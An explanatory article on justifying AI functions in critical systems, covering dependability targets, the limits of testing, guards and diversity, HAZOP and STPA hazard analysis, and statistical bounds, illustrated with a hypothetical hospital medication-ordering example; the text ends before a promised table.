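# Justifying AI functions in critical systems: hazard analysis, verification, diversity and human review

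## What has to be shown before an AI function is trusted in a critical system?

A critical system is one whose failure can cause death, injury or comparable damage. Examples include an airliner's flight controls, a nuclear reactor's shutdown system and a pump that feeds a drug into a patient's vein. Before such a system enters service, its owners must show that it will fail dangerously only very rarely. Engineers call the work of justifying that claim assurance. They developed its methods for mechanical and electrical equipment and later extended them, with some difficulty, to software.

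Some of these systems now contain an AI function, meaning a task, such as reading a scan or drafting a dose, done by a component that learned its behaviour from data. Nobody wrote the rules it follows, and nobody can simply read them from the component afterwards. The traditional justification therefore fails at a particular point, and we need a few terms to identify it.

### Faults, hazards and the assurance case

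*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, revised June 2025) sets out the standard terms. A failure occurs when a system departs from its specified or expected behaviour. A fault is the cause of a failure, such as a broken part or a design mistake. The fault leads to the failure through an error, which is an incorrect value in the system's internal state. For example, if a programmer reverses the conversion from pounds to kilograms in dosing software, the mistake in the code is the fault, the wrong body weight in memory is the error, and the resulting overdose is the failure.

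Engineers can interrupt this chain at any point. They can prevent faults (fault avoidance), or build the system to detect and correct errors before they spread (fault tolerance). Failing that, they can design the system to fail safely, as when a defective train stops and its operator withdraws it from service.

The word "error" has more than one meaning. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, an error is a mistake by flight crew, maintenance staff or developers. Researchers who study human review mostly use the word for any wrong output of the machine, which is what it means in discussions of checks that catch or miss errors.

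A hazard is a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm. Hazards depend on a machine's surroundings as much as on the machine itself. A program that confuses two drug names does no damage in a spelling game but may kill a patient on a hospital ward. This is why the FAA certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers but never software on its own, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*. Engineers look for hazards early, change the design to remove or reduce them, and then look again, because each change can introduce new hazards. For example, a fire suppression system added to protect an electronics bay can itself malfunction.

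This work produces the requirements, which state what the system must bring about in the world. The specification then states how the system will do it. Validation establishes that the requirements are the right ones, meaning that a system that met them would be safe. Verification establishes, by proof, analysis or testing, that the specification and the finished product meet the requirements. Engineers can in principle carry out verification with perfect accuracy, but validation always rests partly on judgement about what the world is like.

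According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, and investigators have traced all the software-related disasters to failures of validation, meaning errors in the requirements or in the understanding of the environment behind them. Their example is the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. MCAS, an automatic function on the aircraft, could push the nose down, and its designers had not dealt with the likelihood and consequences of a fault in a single sensor. A component, including a learned one, can meet its specification and still cause a crash.

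The document that pulls everything together is the assurance case, also called a safety case. It has three ingredients:

- claims, which are statements about the system or its environment ("a harmful overdose will reach a patient less often than once in so many orders");
- evidence, meaning observations, measurements, test results and analyses;
- argument, which connects the two by breaking a claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each of them.

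The tree structure lets a regulator challenge specific assumptions. Each assumption has a place in the tree, so a reader who doubts one can see which claims depend on it.

### How rare is rare enough?

Engineers state the target in one of two ways. A reactor's emergency shutdown acts only when something goes wrong, so the natural measure is the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails when called on once. Flight controls act all the time, so a rate of failures per hour suits them better. The British safety regulator HSE classes protective functions with no more than one demand a year as low-demand systems, which are measured by pfd.

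FAA guidance for airliners classifies failures by their effects. A catastrophic failure condition would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. It must be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to happen in the total operational life of all aircraft of the type. Bloomfield and Rushby convert this requirement into a failure rate. All the aircraft of a modern type together make between 100 million and a billion flights of about 90 minutes each. For no such failure to occur in all those flights, the rate has to be around one failure in a billion hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

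The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the same figure from an objective of less than one accident in ten million flight hours from all systems together. It assumes that a large aircraft has about a hundred failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. Dividing the objective equally among these conditions gives a limit of one in a billion per flight hour for each. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in their classic paper *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, did not consider this requirement excessive. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about one chance in ten of suffering one such failure, and every aircraft carries several systems that could fail this way.

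The FAA also requires designers to assume that any single element will fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and to ensure that the result is not catastrophic.

Outside aviation, engineers usually use IEC 61508, the international standard for safety functions in electrical and programmable equipment. It grades these functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The bands below come from a wall chart by the instrument maker PR electronics.

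| Level | Low demand: probability of failure on demand | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A SIL 1 function may fail dangerously at most once in ten demands, and a SIL 4 function at most once in 10,000. The aircraft target is at the strictest end of SIL 4. Some owners set targets stricter than SIL 4. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their own paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) mention a proposed British reactor whose protection system had to reach a pfd of 10⁻⁹, a hundred times stricter than the figure for the Sizewell B plant twenty years earlier.

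Many AI functions will need nothing like this. Bloomfield and Rushby speculate that weak assurance might correspond to a failure rate of about 10⁻³, modest assurance to 10⁻⁶ and strong assurance to 10⁻⁹. The level a function needs depends on how many copies are in use, how often people rely on them and how bad the harm is. Human performance is a natural comparison, but it may be too lenient a standard. Herbert Diess, the former head of Volkswagen, thought the public would still see driverless cars as a disaster if they cut Germany's annual road deaths from about 3,200 to 320.

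### Why testing alone does not reach the high targets

Simple arithmetic shows why more testing cannot establish that a system meets the strictest targets, though people tend to say after a crash that the makers should have tested more.

Littlewood and Strigini suppose that a program fails at some constant but unknown rate. An observer has a prior belief about that rate, which they describe with two parameters, *a* and *b* (a gamma distribution). The program then runs for *t₀* hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing comes out as

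((*b* + *t₀*) / (*b* + *t₀* + *t*))^*a*

For an observer who starts from what they call complete ignorance, with no other information about the program at all (*a* = 1 and *b* = 0), this shrinks to

*t₀* / (*t₀* + *t*)

When *t* equals *t₀*, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Its chance of getting through the next billion hours is about one in a million. To have an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the tester must first observe a billion hours without failure, which would take about 115,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies in parallel would still take more than a century.

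The assumption of "complete ignorance" is open to objection, because engineers know something about what they have built, and statisticians disagree about how to represent knowing nothing. Littlewood and Strigini accept this but reply that adjusting the assumption does not close a gap of several orders of magnitude. Classical statistics gives much the same answer. Strong prior belief does change the result, but in their worked example, an observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours after only 1,000 hours of testing must more or less have believed that figure from the start. The test adds almost nothing, so support for the claim has to come from elsewhere.

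All this assumes a test with no failures. If failures occur, developers can repair the faults and continue testing, but the gains get smaller. In data from one command and control system, the total test time after the 40th failure was 22 times the program's average time to failure at that point. After the 130th failure, it was 70 times. The gains shrink because the faults that cause frequent failures are found and removed early, leaving the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in about 5,000 years of running. Each repair can also introduce a new fault.

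For a target such as a pfd of 10⁻³, the number of tests needed is manageable, and the harder problem is the quality of the test. The testers have to draw cases at random from the operational profile (the distribution of situations the system will meet in use), reliably tell right answers from wrong ones, and argue that the future will resemble the past. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests possible, and that the limit was now doubt about the test equipment and the judging of results. They also complained that readers credited them with a fixed limit on what testing can show, often 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, when they had set none. How far testing can go depends on the system and on what its owners can afford.

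Testing may well be enough where the stakes are moderate. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this for some AI functions, provided the tests are statistically valid, which ordinary benchmark runs are not.

### How conventional software gets there, and what a learned component lacks

Airliners fly with software in critical roles, and their safety record is excellent. The figure of 115,000 years applies only when engineers have no other information about the software. With conventional software they have a great deal, because people designed it and other people can inspect the design.

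Analysts first validate the requirements against the hazards. Reviewers then show that the specification is correct and complete with respect to the requirements, and that the code is correct and complete with respect to the specification. They also show that any code nobody asked for, such as the unused parts of a software library, does no harm. Most of this work is slow reading, static analysis and testing. Mathematical proof plays a small part in aviation and could play a larger one. Together, these steps give good reason to think that the program contains few faults or none, and a program without faults does not fail.

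Under conservative Bayesian inference, that confidence lets a feasible amount of testing support a much stronger claim. The lifetime figure isn't needed on the first day. Few aircraft of a new type fly in the first year, so confidence for perhaps 100,000 hours is enough, and each year without failures then supports the claim for the next. Bloomfield and Rushby concede to Koopman, a critic, that early passengers run a greater risk under this scheme, but they hold that the risk is tolerable from the start if the design was inspected first.

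Not everyone in the field finds the chain convincing. Littlewood and Strigini argue that following good practice is evidence that a program may be free of faults, but not evidence for any particular failure rate. They found it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what following the recommended practices for a given SIL achieves. A method's past success is also limited evidence. On the simplest assumptions, if ten out of ten projects have succeeded, there is still a one in twelve chance that the next one falls short. Proofs can contain mistakes too, and they apply to a description of the product, not to the product itself. The flight record answers some of these doubts, since it is good evidence that aviation's whole regime works, including its practice of reporting and investigating every incident. However, it does not show which parts of the regime are responsible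 for that success, or whether they would work elsewhere.

Only some links of this chain hold for a learned component. Engineers can still describe the environment, look for hazards and write requirements for the whole system, at least when the AI has one definite job. But the component itself usually has no specification, because machine learning tends to be used for tasks that people can't define exactly, such as recognising a pedestrian in a camera image. It also has no design that reviewers can read. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the component does well on its examples, and developers hope it will do well on similar cases but have no strong method for guaranteeing it. Without a specification to prove against or a design to follow, reviewers cannot build up the prior confidence that would make a feasible amount of testing sufficient. They have to rely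 on observation, so the even bet applies.

Generative models bring a further complication. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) 

describes it: when a system draws its outputs from a probability distribution, a yes-or-no verdict on its correctness no longer fits. The point is easy to overstate, since aviation's target is a probability too. But a reviewer does lose something, because the same case can come out right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday.

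### Two positions: guard the AI, or earn confidence in it

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that if nobody can show that the learned component is nearly free of faults, the safety argument should rely on it as little as possible. They call this the dependability perspective. Engineers who adopt it assume that the AI will sometimes be wrong and surround it with other components that guard against the consequences, ideally simple ones that can be assured by traditional methods. Engineers have long treated bought-in software of uncertain origin the same way, using it inside critical systems without relying on it.

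The alternative, which they call the trustworthiness perspective, is to work on the AI itself through careful training, testing, internal restrictions and analysis until it deserves confidence. *Update Opacity* (2026) cites a broader ISO/IEC definition of trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way, which includes accountability and privacy as well as reliability. The discussion here concerns only dangerous failures.

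*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), on AI systems that plan and carry out actions, treats trustworthiness as an engineering property to be built in from the outset at specific points between perception and action, with mechanisms and measurements for each. It also calls for checks against real incidents as well as benchmarks. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) propose extending conventional assurance with causal models of the system and its environment, so that engineers can better assess whether the requirements are complete. They expect some uncertainty to remain whatever engineers do.

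Much of the disagreement is about whether a guard can do its job without AI. It can for a drone that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace, because a conventional navigation system can track the drone's position and override the AI at the boundary. A self-driving car is harder, because a guard against collisions with pedestrians has to detect them, and the good ways of doing so use machine learning. Simple emergency braking is less dependent on machine learning, but it covers only some accidents and brakes abruptly. As Bloomfield and Rushby say, the dependability camp here needs what the other camp is trying to build. They describe a spectrum of safety cases that rely to varying degrees on the quality of the AI.

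They object that people at the far end of that spectrum often don't ask how much harm is possible and how much confidence it calls for. That seems a fair criticism of practice, though it does not show that the approach must fail. For the strict targets, the burden of proof still lies with anyone who claims full credit for a learned component. Better models make fewer errors, but a lower error count does not by itself justify a bound on the errors that remain.

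### A medication order as an example

In an invented example, a hospital's AI function reads a patient's record and drafts a medication order that specifies the drug, its dose, and how and how often to give it. A wrong order can kill the patient, so every order goes through three layers before it takes effect. A layer is any check, by software or by a person, that can stop an error before it does harm.

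A conventional program compares the dose with fixed limits for that drug and the patient's weight, and blocks anything outside them. This program is a guard, a separate component that checks the AI's output while the system runs and can override it. It is meant to stop gross overdoses with near certainty, but it does not check whether the patient needs the drug. Because its rules are short and written down, engineers can assure it in the traditional way.

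A second AI model, from a different developer, also reads the case and flags any disagreement with the draft. It is meant to catch errors of understanding, such as missing an allergy that appears only in a free-text note. The hospital is relying on diversity, which means using components built differently in the hope that they do not fail on the same cases.

Finally, a pharmacist approves the order, changes it or sends it back. The pharmacist is a reviewer, who checks an output before it takes effect, rather than a supervisor, who watches a system that is already acting and is expected to step in. The pharmacist's job is to catch what the software cannot judge, phoning the ward if necessary.

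A layer's miss rate is the share of errors it lets through. Before an order reaches the pharmacist, earlier layers have removed absurd doses and the mistakes that the second model spotted. The wrong orders that remain tend to look reasonable, such as a normal dose of a plausible drug for a patient who should not have it. For the pharmacist, the conditional miss rate matters more, which is the share of these remaining errors that the pharmacist also lets through. It may be high even for a pharmacist who is very good at spotting absurd doses.

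## Can the hazards of an AI function be found in advance?

Hazard analysis is a structured search for the ways a system could do harm. Engineers use it to learn which failures to expect and how many they can tolerate, much as a hospital must know this about wrong orders before it can hold its pharmacist to a standard. No method guarantees a complete list of hazards, but a good one makes people consider cases they would otherwise skip and leaves a record that others can challenge.

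### Guidewords for a medication order

HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, originated in the process industries in the 1970s. A team divides the system into parts, called nodes, and lists each part's important attributes. The team then combines each attribute with guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" (*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, 2022). For every combination, the team asks what the deviation would look like, what could cause it and what would stop it.

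In the medication example, the node is the drafting of an order, and its attributes are the drug, dose, route and timing. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* lists a related technique with the guidewords "incorrect", "omission" and "late", which suit this case well. A learned component needs more guidewords. The *AI Airlock Hallucination Simulation Report* from the MHRA, the British medicines regulator, includes fabricated content among the hallucinations (false outputs) of medical AI. In a talk for HSE that does not necessarily reflect HSE policy, Chambers (2025) proposed "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift".

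Part of the hospital's analysis might look like this:

| Guideword | Example | What might stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Late | The draft appears after the dose was due | No layer; each one adds delay |
| Absent | The draft omits a drug the patient already takes | The second model or the pharmacist, if the drug is in the record |
| Wrong | The dose is ten times too high | The guard |
| Fabricated | The draft relies on a kidney test that nobody ran | The second model, or a pharmacist who looks for the test |
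| Biased | Doses run slightly low for a group that was rare in the training data | Probably no layer, because each order looks normal |
| Plausible but false | The drug suits the diagnosis but not this patient | The pharmacist, and perhaps the second model |

The table already shows two gaps in the design. All three layers check one order at a time, so they cannot catch a bias that shows only across thousands of orders. The hospital needs a regular audit by patient group to catch that kind of bias. It also needs a time limit on review.

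"Plausible but false" has its own row because such an output gives the reviewer no warning. Staff at ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, similarly described chatbots as designed to sound definitive, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Misuse of AI chatbots in health care* (2026).

Each extra guideword adds questions to the analysis, and six guidewords with four attributes already give 24 for a single node. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns that the number of combinations can become unmanageable and that the result depends heavily on the analyst's ability. Menon and Rainer (2025), who extend HAZOP to ethical hazards, care more about the discussion a guideword starts than about working through the list by rote.

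### The pharmacist inside the control loop

HAZOP tells the hospital that a pharmacist might have to catch an unsafe order. It is less good at explaining why a competent pharmacist would approve one. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of MIT developed, starts from the idea that accidents come from inadequate control, often with every part working as its designers intended. Thomas, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report*, applied it to the alert software of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former members of the armed forces. Their steps carry over to the medication order:

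1. Define the losses and hazards. The loss is a patient's death or serious injury. One hazard is that a patient receives a drug or dose that is unsafe for them, and another is that a patient goes without a drug they need.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who directs whom and what information comes back. Managers set staffing levels and targets for the pharmacist. The pharmacist approves, changes or returns orders, using the draft, the second model's flags and the patient's record. A nurse gives the drug and records how the patient responds.
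3. List the unsafe control actions, meaning actions that lead to a hazard in a particular context.
4. Trace the loss scenarios, which explain why each unsafe action might happen.

In the third step, analysts using STPA consider four ways an action can be unsafe. A controller can cause a hazard by not taking an action, by taking it, or by taking it too early, too late or in the wrong order. If the action continues over time, the controller can also stop it too soon or let it go on too long. For example, the pharmacist might fail to approve an urgent antibiotic, approve penicillin for an allergic patient, or approve a dose before the blood test that should determine it. An infusion might continue after the patient's condition has changed.

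The fourth step takes the hospital's workload into account. The pharmacist might approve the penicillin despite the second model's flag because the flag looked exactly like dozens of trivial ones that morning. Thomas and colleagues describe this cause at the VA, where an alert about a dangerous interaction could look the same as one of little clinical importance. The pharmacist may also have learned from earlier false alerts to distrust them all. Or managers may have seen how quickly the AI drafts orders and cut the time allowed for checking.

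Some causes arise outside direct patient care. Only three or four people maintained the VA's thousands of alert rules. They mostly learned that a rule had broken when a clinician chose to report it, and the log they needed to diagnose the fault went back only 30 days. The analysis also lists as a hazard that poor software could wear staff down and leave fewer of them available for care. The VA's alerts follow written rules rather than a learned model, but these causes have little to do with how the software reaches its output, so a hospital that uses AI should expect them too.

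A human reviewer is also a controller, so adding one changes the system. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) therefore has analysts repeat STPA after they add human oversight or a technical safeguard. Such analysis takes time. For *From Silos to Systems* (2024), three analysts met regularly from February to August 2023 to work on two analyses of insulin dosing by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). They still left out the conditions of real clinical use, because the technology was at the research stage. A hospital would have to include those conditions, because one of them is the pharmacist's workload.

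### Harm with no component broken

ISO 21448, the car industry's standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned but the design cannot cope with the situation. For example, a car's camera may work perfectly while the software mistakes a pedestrian on a poster for a real one, making the car brake hard with a lorry behind it.

An AI function ordinarily fails by producing a wrong output while the processor runs correctly and the weights are intact. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023) therefore uses ISO 21448 in the safety analysis of a driverless train. It also calls for monitoring throughout the train's life to detect situations that nobody knew about during development.

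In a hospital example from Thomas and colleagues, a patient mentions a drug that another doctor prescribed, and the clinician types it into the notes as free text. The alert software checks only formally entered drugs, as its designers intended, so no alert appears. The hospital has to change the design or how people enter the information, because replacing a part would not help.

### From a hazard to a required miss rate

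A hazard becomes a usable requirement when it has a tolerable rate. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes how aviation engineers derive such requirements for the whole system from the severity of each failure condition. Under the NHS guidance, part of the whole-system requirements should be passed down to the learned component. If the safety argument relies on a pharmacist, the pharmacist needs a share of those requirements too.

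Suppose the hospital processes 200,000 orders a year and decides that a harmful order may reach a patient at most once in 100,000 orders, or twice a year. All the figures here are invented. The AI drafts a harmful order once in 200, which makes 1,000 a year. The guard misses half of these, leaving 500. The second model misses a fifth of those, leaving 100 for the pharmacist. If only two of the 100 may get through, the pharmacist's conditional miss rate must be no higher than 2%. In general,

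required conditional miss rate = tolerable rate / (AI's error rate × guard's miss rate × second model's conditional miss rate)

which here is 0.00001 / (0.005 × 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.02.

The hospital can now see how much depends on each figure. If it has no good evidence about the second model, it should assume that the model stops nothing. The pharmacist then faces 500 harmful orders and can miss at most 0.4% of them if harm is to stay within the tolerable number. If the second model works as hoped but the pharmacist misses one harmful order in five, 20 reach patients each year, ten times the tolerable number. The hospital would need to measure whether real reviewers come close to a 2% miss rate.

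Many safety arguments end with a sentence such as "a pharmacist reviews every order". Without a maximum acceptable miss rate, that sentence cannot support a claim about harm, because there is no standard for judging whether the pharmacist is good enough.

The least reliable number in the calculation is often the AI's own error rate. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) calls the probability of failure in AI systems an open problem, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Analysts sometimes use words such as "remote" or "improbable" instead, but the calculation needs numbers. Even a rough numerical range would at least show whether the hospital needs a reviewer who misses one error in five or one in 500. For the biased doses in the table, the hospital should set a separate limit for each patient group, because a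 low overall error rate can hide a high one in a small group.

### Boundaries drawn too narrowly

Analysts find only the hazards inside the boundary they draw for the analysis. *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, 2023) applies STPA to two systems whose effects reach well beyond the software.

One system that Jatho and colleagues analyzed was the risk scoring in American prescription drug monitoring programs. Doctors and pharmacists in most states must check a patient's score for drug misuse before they prescribe or dispense certain drugs, and many of the scores come from machine learning. The programs are meant to reduce addiction and overdose deaths, but the score targets drug diversion, meaning the illegal distribution or abuse of prescription drugs. Jatho and colleagues found that the system could work against its purpose. Doctors whose patients have high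 scores may refuse to treat them to protect their own ratings, and the refused patients may turn to something more dangerous. As the programs spread, diversion fell and overdose deaths rose, which is consistent with this account but does not prove it.

The scores are also often wrong. Jatho and colleagues cite work by Kilby on similar data, in which only 11% of the patients in the top 1% of scores were true positives. A developer who analyses only the model sees these errors as a false positive rate, but an analysis that includes the clinic shows that patients may lose treatment for no reason.

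The other system was face recognition in criminal investigations, where the team identified 21 hazardous states and 32 unsafe control actions. In one scenario, the software returns a photograph of someone who only looks like the offender, a witness wrongly confirms the match, and the police obtain an arrest warrant. The witness's confirmation is less independent than it seems, because the software has chosen a face that resembles the offender's, and witnesses are least likely to catch that kind of error.

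The main findings of these studies were not new, although Bloomfield and Rushby write that the studies found previously unrecognised hazards. Jatho and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers had already found, after substantial work, the mismatch between the score's target and its purpose. The team drew on published research and had no direct access to the scoring system or to the police version of the face recognition system. Its studies show that STPA raises such problems early and in an orderly way, but not how many of them a team without that research would have found.

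Invented text in medical transcripts is a simpler case. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system, can add phrases that nobody spoke, and that in medical records this can produce incorrect lists of prescribed drugs. They give no rate. The hazard appears when the boundary includes everyone who later relies on the record. If the software is considered only as a typing aid, it seems to pose little danger, because a doctor can correct a bad sentence. In the medication example, the AI function, the second model and the pharmacist all read the record, so an invented drug could mislead all three, and each would seem to confirm the others.

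### Hazard analyses written by language models

HAZOP and STPA analyses take a lot of expert time, so engineers have begun to use language models to draft them. Studies of this approach have had mixed results, partly because they measure different things.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models the same piping diagram and compared their worksheets with one that experts had prepared. All four scored above 86% for similarity, but only 19% to 37% of the accident scenarios made sense. A reviewer who skims such a worksheet will probably overrate it because it looks so much like an expert's. The models included GPT-4o, which newer models have long overtaken.

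*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) reports much better figures. Human annotators judged 39 of 50 unsafe control actions (78%) and 49 of 50 loss scenarios correct and useful. However, an engineer reviewed and added to the unsafe control actions before the model wrote the scenarios. The test case, an aircraft braking system, also came from the published STPA handbook, which the model may have seen in training. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA on their own and found that neither used systems thinking or followed up on its earlier output.

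Most of these percentages are the share of a model's suggestions that people accepted, which can be high even when the most important hazard is missing. None is the share of real hazards that the model found, because nobody has a complete list to compare against. The experts' worksheet is only one team's view. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, expects five experienced engineers to produce five different fault trees (diagrams of how faults combine to cause a failure) for the same system.

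Siddique's main worry is that engineers who start from an AI's draft list of hazards spend most of their effort verifying what is on it and little looking for what is missing. He suggests that the engineer write an analysis first and only then ask the AI to find gaps, or that both work separately and someone merge the results. The argument is plausible and the remedy would take little effort, but his evidence is a formal model with estimated values, not an experiment.

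Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, treat the drafting tool itself as a source of hazards. Such a tool can cite a safety standard that does not exist, or leave no record of which model produced a result. Their own tool creates a slot for every combination of controller, action and type of unsafe action, and the model must fill it or explain why it does not apply. This stops the model from skipping a combination, but its answers can still be wrong. In a test where the tool analysed its own design, a stronger pair of models recovered 18 of the tool's 21 behavioural principles and a weaker pair recovered 12. This suggests better models will help, but the test did not compare the hazards they identified with an expert's.

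The people who check these AI-drafted analyses also miss some errors. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes testing them by asking them to find two or three errors planted in a plausible analysis, without telling them how many there are. In a separate exercise, they work through HAZOP guidewords for 90 minutes without automated help. A hospital that uses AI to draft its hazard analysis could run both exercises with few resources.

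### One job or any job

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that hazard analysis is feasible for an AI with a specific function, because engineers can use the function and its setting to work out what might go wrong. They suggest asking what an incompetent or malicious human would do in the same job. For a general-purpose model, analysts would have to consider every task people might give it and every place they might use it. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) likewise says that listing every possible harm is intractable, and uses a taxonomy to guide the search.

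A test by ECRI shows why hazards can be hard to find in advance. Its staff asked a chatbot whether they could place the return electrode for electrosurgery over a patient's shoulder blade. The chatbot approved the placement, which would have put the patient at risk of burns, as 24x7's *AI chatbots top annual list health technology hazards* reports. An analyst of a surgical advice tool would ask about electrode placement early on, but an analyst of a general chatbot would have millions of possible questions to consider.

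The distinction seems right, but a specific function is not enough by itself. The prescription scores had a specific function, yet their most serious hazards lay outside the model. Hazard analysis can also be possible when the model is general-purpose. A hospital can build its drafting function on such a model, block other uses and analyse only the drafting. Bloomfield and Rushby note that this restriction removes some hazards altogether, since a medical advice system need not pass on requests for chemical weapons instructions.

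The underlying model may still change. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover a general model's capabilities only after training, and that suppliers may update the model outside the system owner's control. An update could change what kinds of wrong order the AI drafts and how often, and so change the miss rate the hospital must require of its pharmacist. The hospital therefore needs a contract that fixes the model's version, or at least gives it notice of each update and time to repeat the analysis.

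## What can testing and proof establish about a learned component?

The hospital's calculation began with an invented figure of one harmful draft in every 200 orders. A real hospital could replace that figure with evidence by running the AI function on many cases and counting the failures, or by having someone analyse the trained network mathematically and prove that certain failures cannot happen. Testing works on any component but supports only moderate claims. Proof can rule out a failure completely, but so far only for fairly small networks and for requirements that people can write as formulas.

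### The rule of three

Suppose that a component fails with a fixed probability *p* on each demand, and that testers choose their cases independently. The chance that it handles *n* cases without a failure is

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*np*)

If *p* is large, a clean run would be a remarkable piece of luck. Testers usually draw the line at 5%. Setting e^(−*np*) equal to 0.05 gives *np* = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so at 95% confidence

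*p* ≤ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, a test of 3,000 orders without a failure supports a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of one in 1,000. Supporting a pfd of one in 100,000 takes 300,000 orders without a failure. The example hospital handles 200,000 orders a year, so the smaller test would take less than a week and the larger one a year and a half.

"95% confidence" means that a component with a pfd worse than 3/*n* would have failed at least once in 95% or more of such tests. An observer who knows nothing else about the component should still give it only an even chance of handling the next 3,000 orders without failure, according to Littlewood and Strigini.

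The rule of three applies only when a test finds no failures, and an AI that drafts a harmful order once in 200 would produce about 15 in 3,000. The hospital can still calculate a 95% upper limit from those 15 failures, which is about 23 in 3,000, or one in 130. If the hospital uses that cautious figure in its calculation, the pharmacist's maximum conditional miss rate drops from 2% to 1.3%. The rule of three also applies to testing pharmacists. To support a miss rate of 2%, the hospital would need to test a pharmacist on 150 harmful orders, and the pharmacist would have to catch every one.

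### Why a benchmark score is not a failure rate

A count of test failures is evidence about real use only if the test cases are drawn at random from the operational profile, the results are judged reliably, and nothing important changes afterwards. Bloomfield and Rushby consider these conditions very demanding.

Sampling can go wrong without anyone noticing. Suppose one order in 50 is for a child, and the AI gets one in 20 of those wrong. These errors alone give a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of one in 1,000, but a test on adult wards will never reveal them, however long it runs.

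The result depends just as much on how reliably the reviewer spots harmful drafts. If the reviewer misses half of them, 3,000 apparently clean orders support a claimed probability of failure on demand (pfd) no better than one in 500.

Independence is harder to check. If 3,000 orders come from 100 patients, many of them are nearly the same test. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that when assessors doubt independence, more failure-free tests can, past some point, reduce their confidence in a bound. A very long run without failures makes it more believable that the tests were repeating each other, in which case they amount to little more than a single test. Confidence cannot fall in this way if the assessor thinks the software may be entirely free of faults.

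The inputs can also drift. The hospital may start to stock a new drug, or doctors may write their notes differently once they know that an AI reads them. If the supplier updates the model, the count strictly has to restart from zero.

Benchmark scores do not meet most of these conditions. Benchmark writers pick questions because they are hard, easy to mark or good at separating one model from another, whether or not they come up often on a ward. Published questions can end up in training data, and answer keys contain mistakes. The supplier may also have tested a different version of the model from the one the hospital will use. A score of 98% on a medical exam may well show that one model is better than another, but the hospital cannot convert the other 2% into a rate of harmful orders. It would learn more by running the AI silently beside the existing process for a few weeks, on incoming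 orders, while senior pharmacists judge the drafts.

### What prior confidence adds

Conservative Bayesian inference improves on the even bet by including what the observer already knows about the component, without requiring the observer to describe their beliefs in full.

Let *c* be the assessor's confidence, before any testing, that the component is fault-free and so will never fail. With the remaining probability, 1 − *c*, it has faults. Write *x* for the chance that a faulty component handles one demand correctly. The chance of *n* clean demands is then *c* + (1 − *c*)*x*^*n*, and the chance of *n* + *m* clean demands has the same form. Dividing one by the other gives the chance of *m* further clean demands after *n* clean ones:

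(*c* + (1 − *c*)*x*^(*n*+*m*)) / (*c* + (1 − *c*)*x*^*n*)

Nobody knows *x*, so the assessor conservatively uses whichever value between 0 and 1 makes the result smallest. Spreading the assessor's doubt over many values of *x* cannot make the result smaller, because the top and bottom of the fraction then become averages, and a ratio of two averages is never lower than the lowest of the individual ratios.

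The worst *x* is an intermediate value, because a very unreliable component would have failed the test and a nearly perfect one would survive the next *m* demands as well. For *c* = 0.95 and *m* = 10*n*, the worst component has a 78% chance of passing the test and a 9% chance of surviving ten times as many demands afterwards. The formula then gives about 0.96. Bloomfield and Rushby use this result to say that an assessor with 95% prior confidence who sees *n* hours without failure can expect another 10*n*.

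The table gives the guaranteed minimum chance of no failure for several values of *c*.

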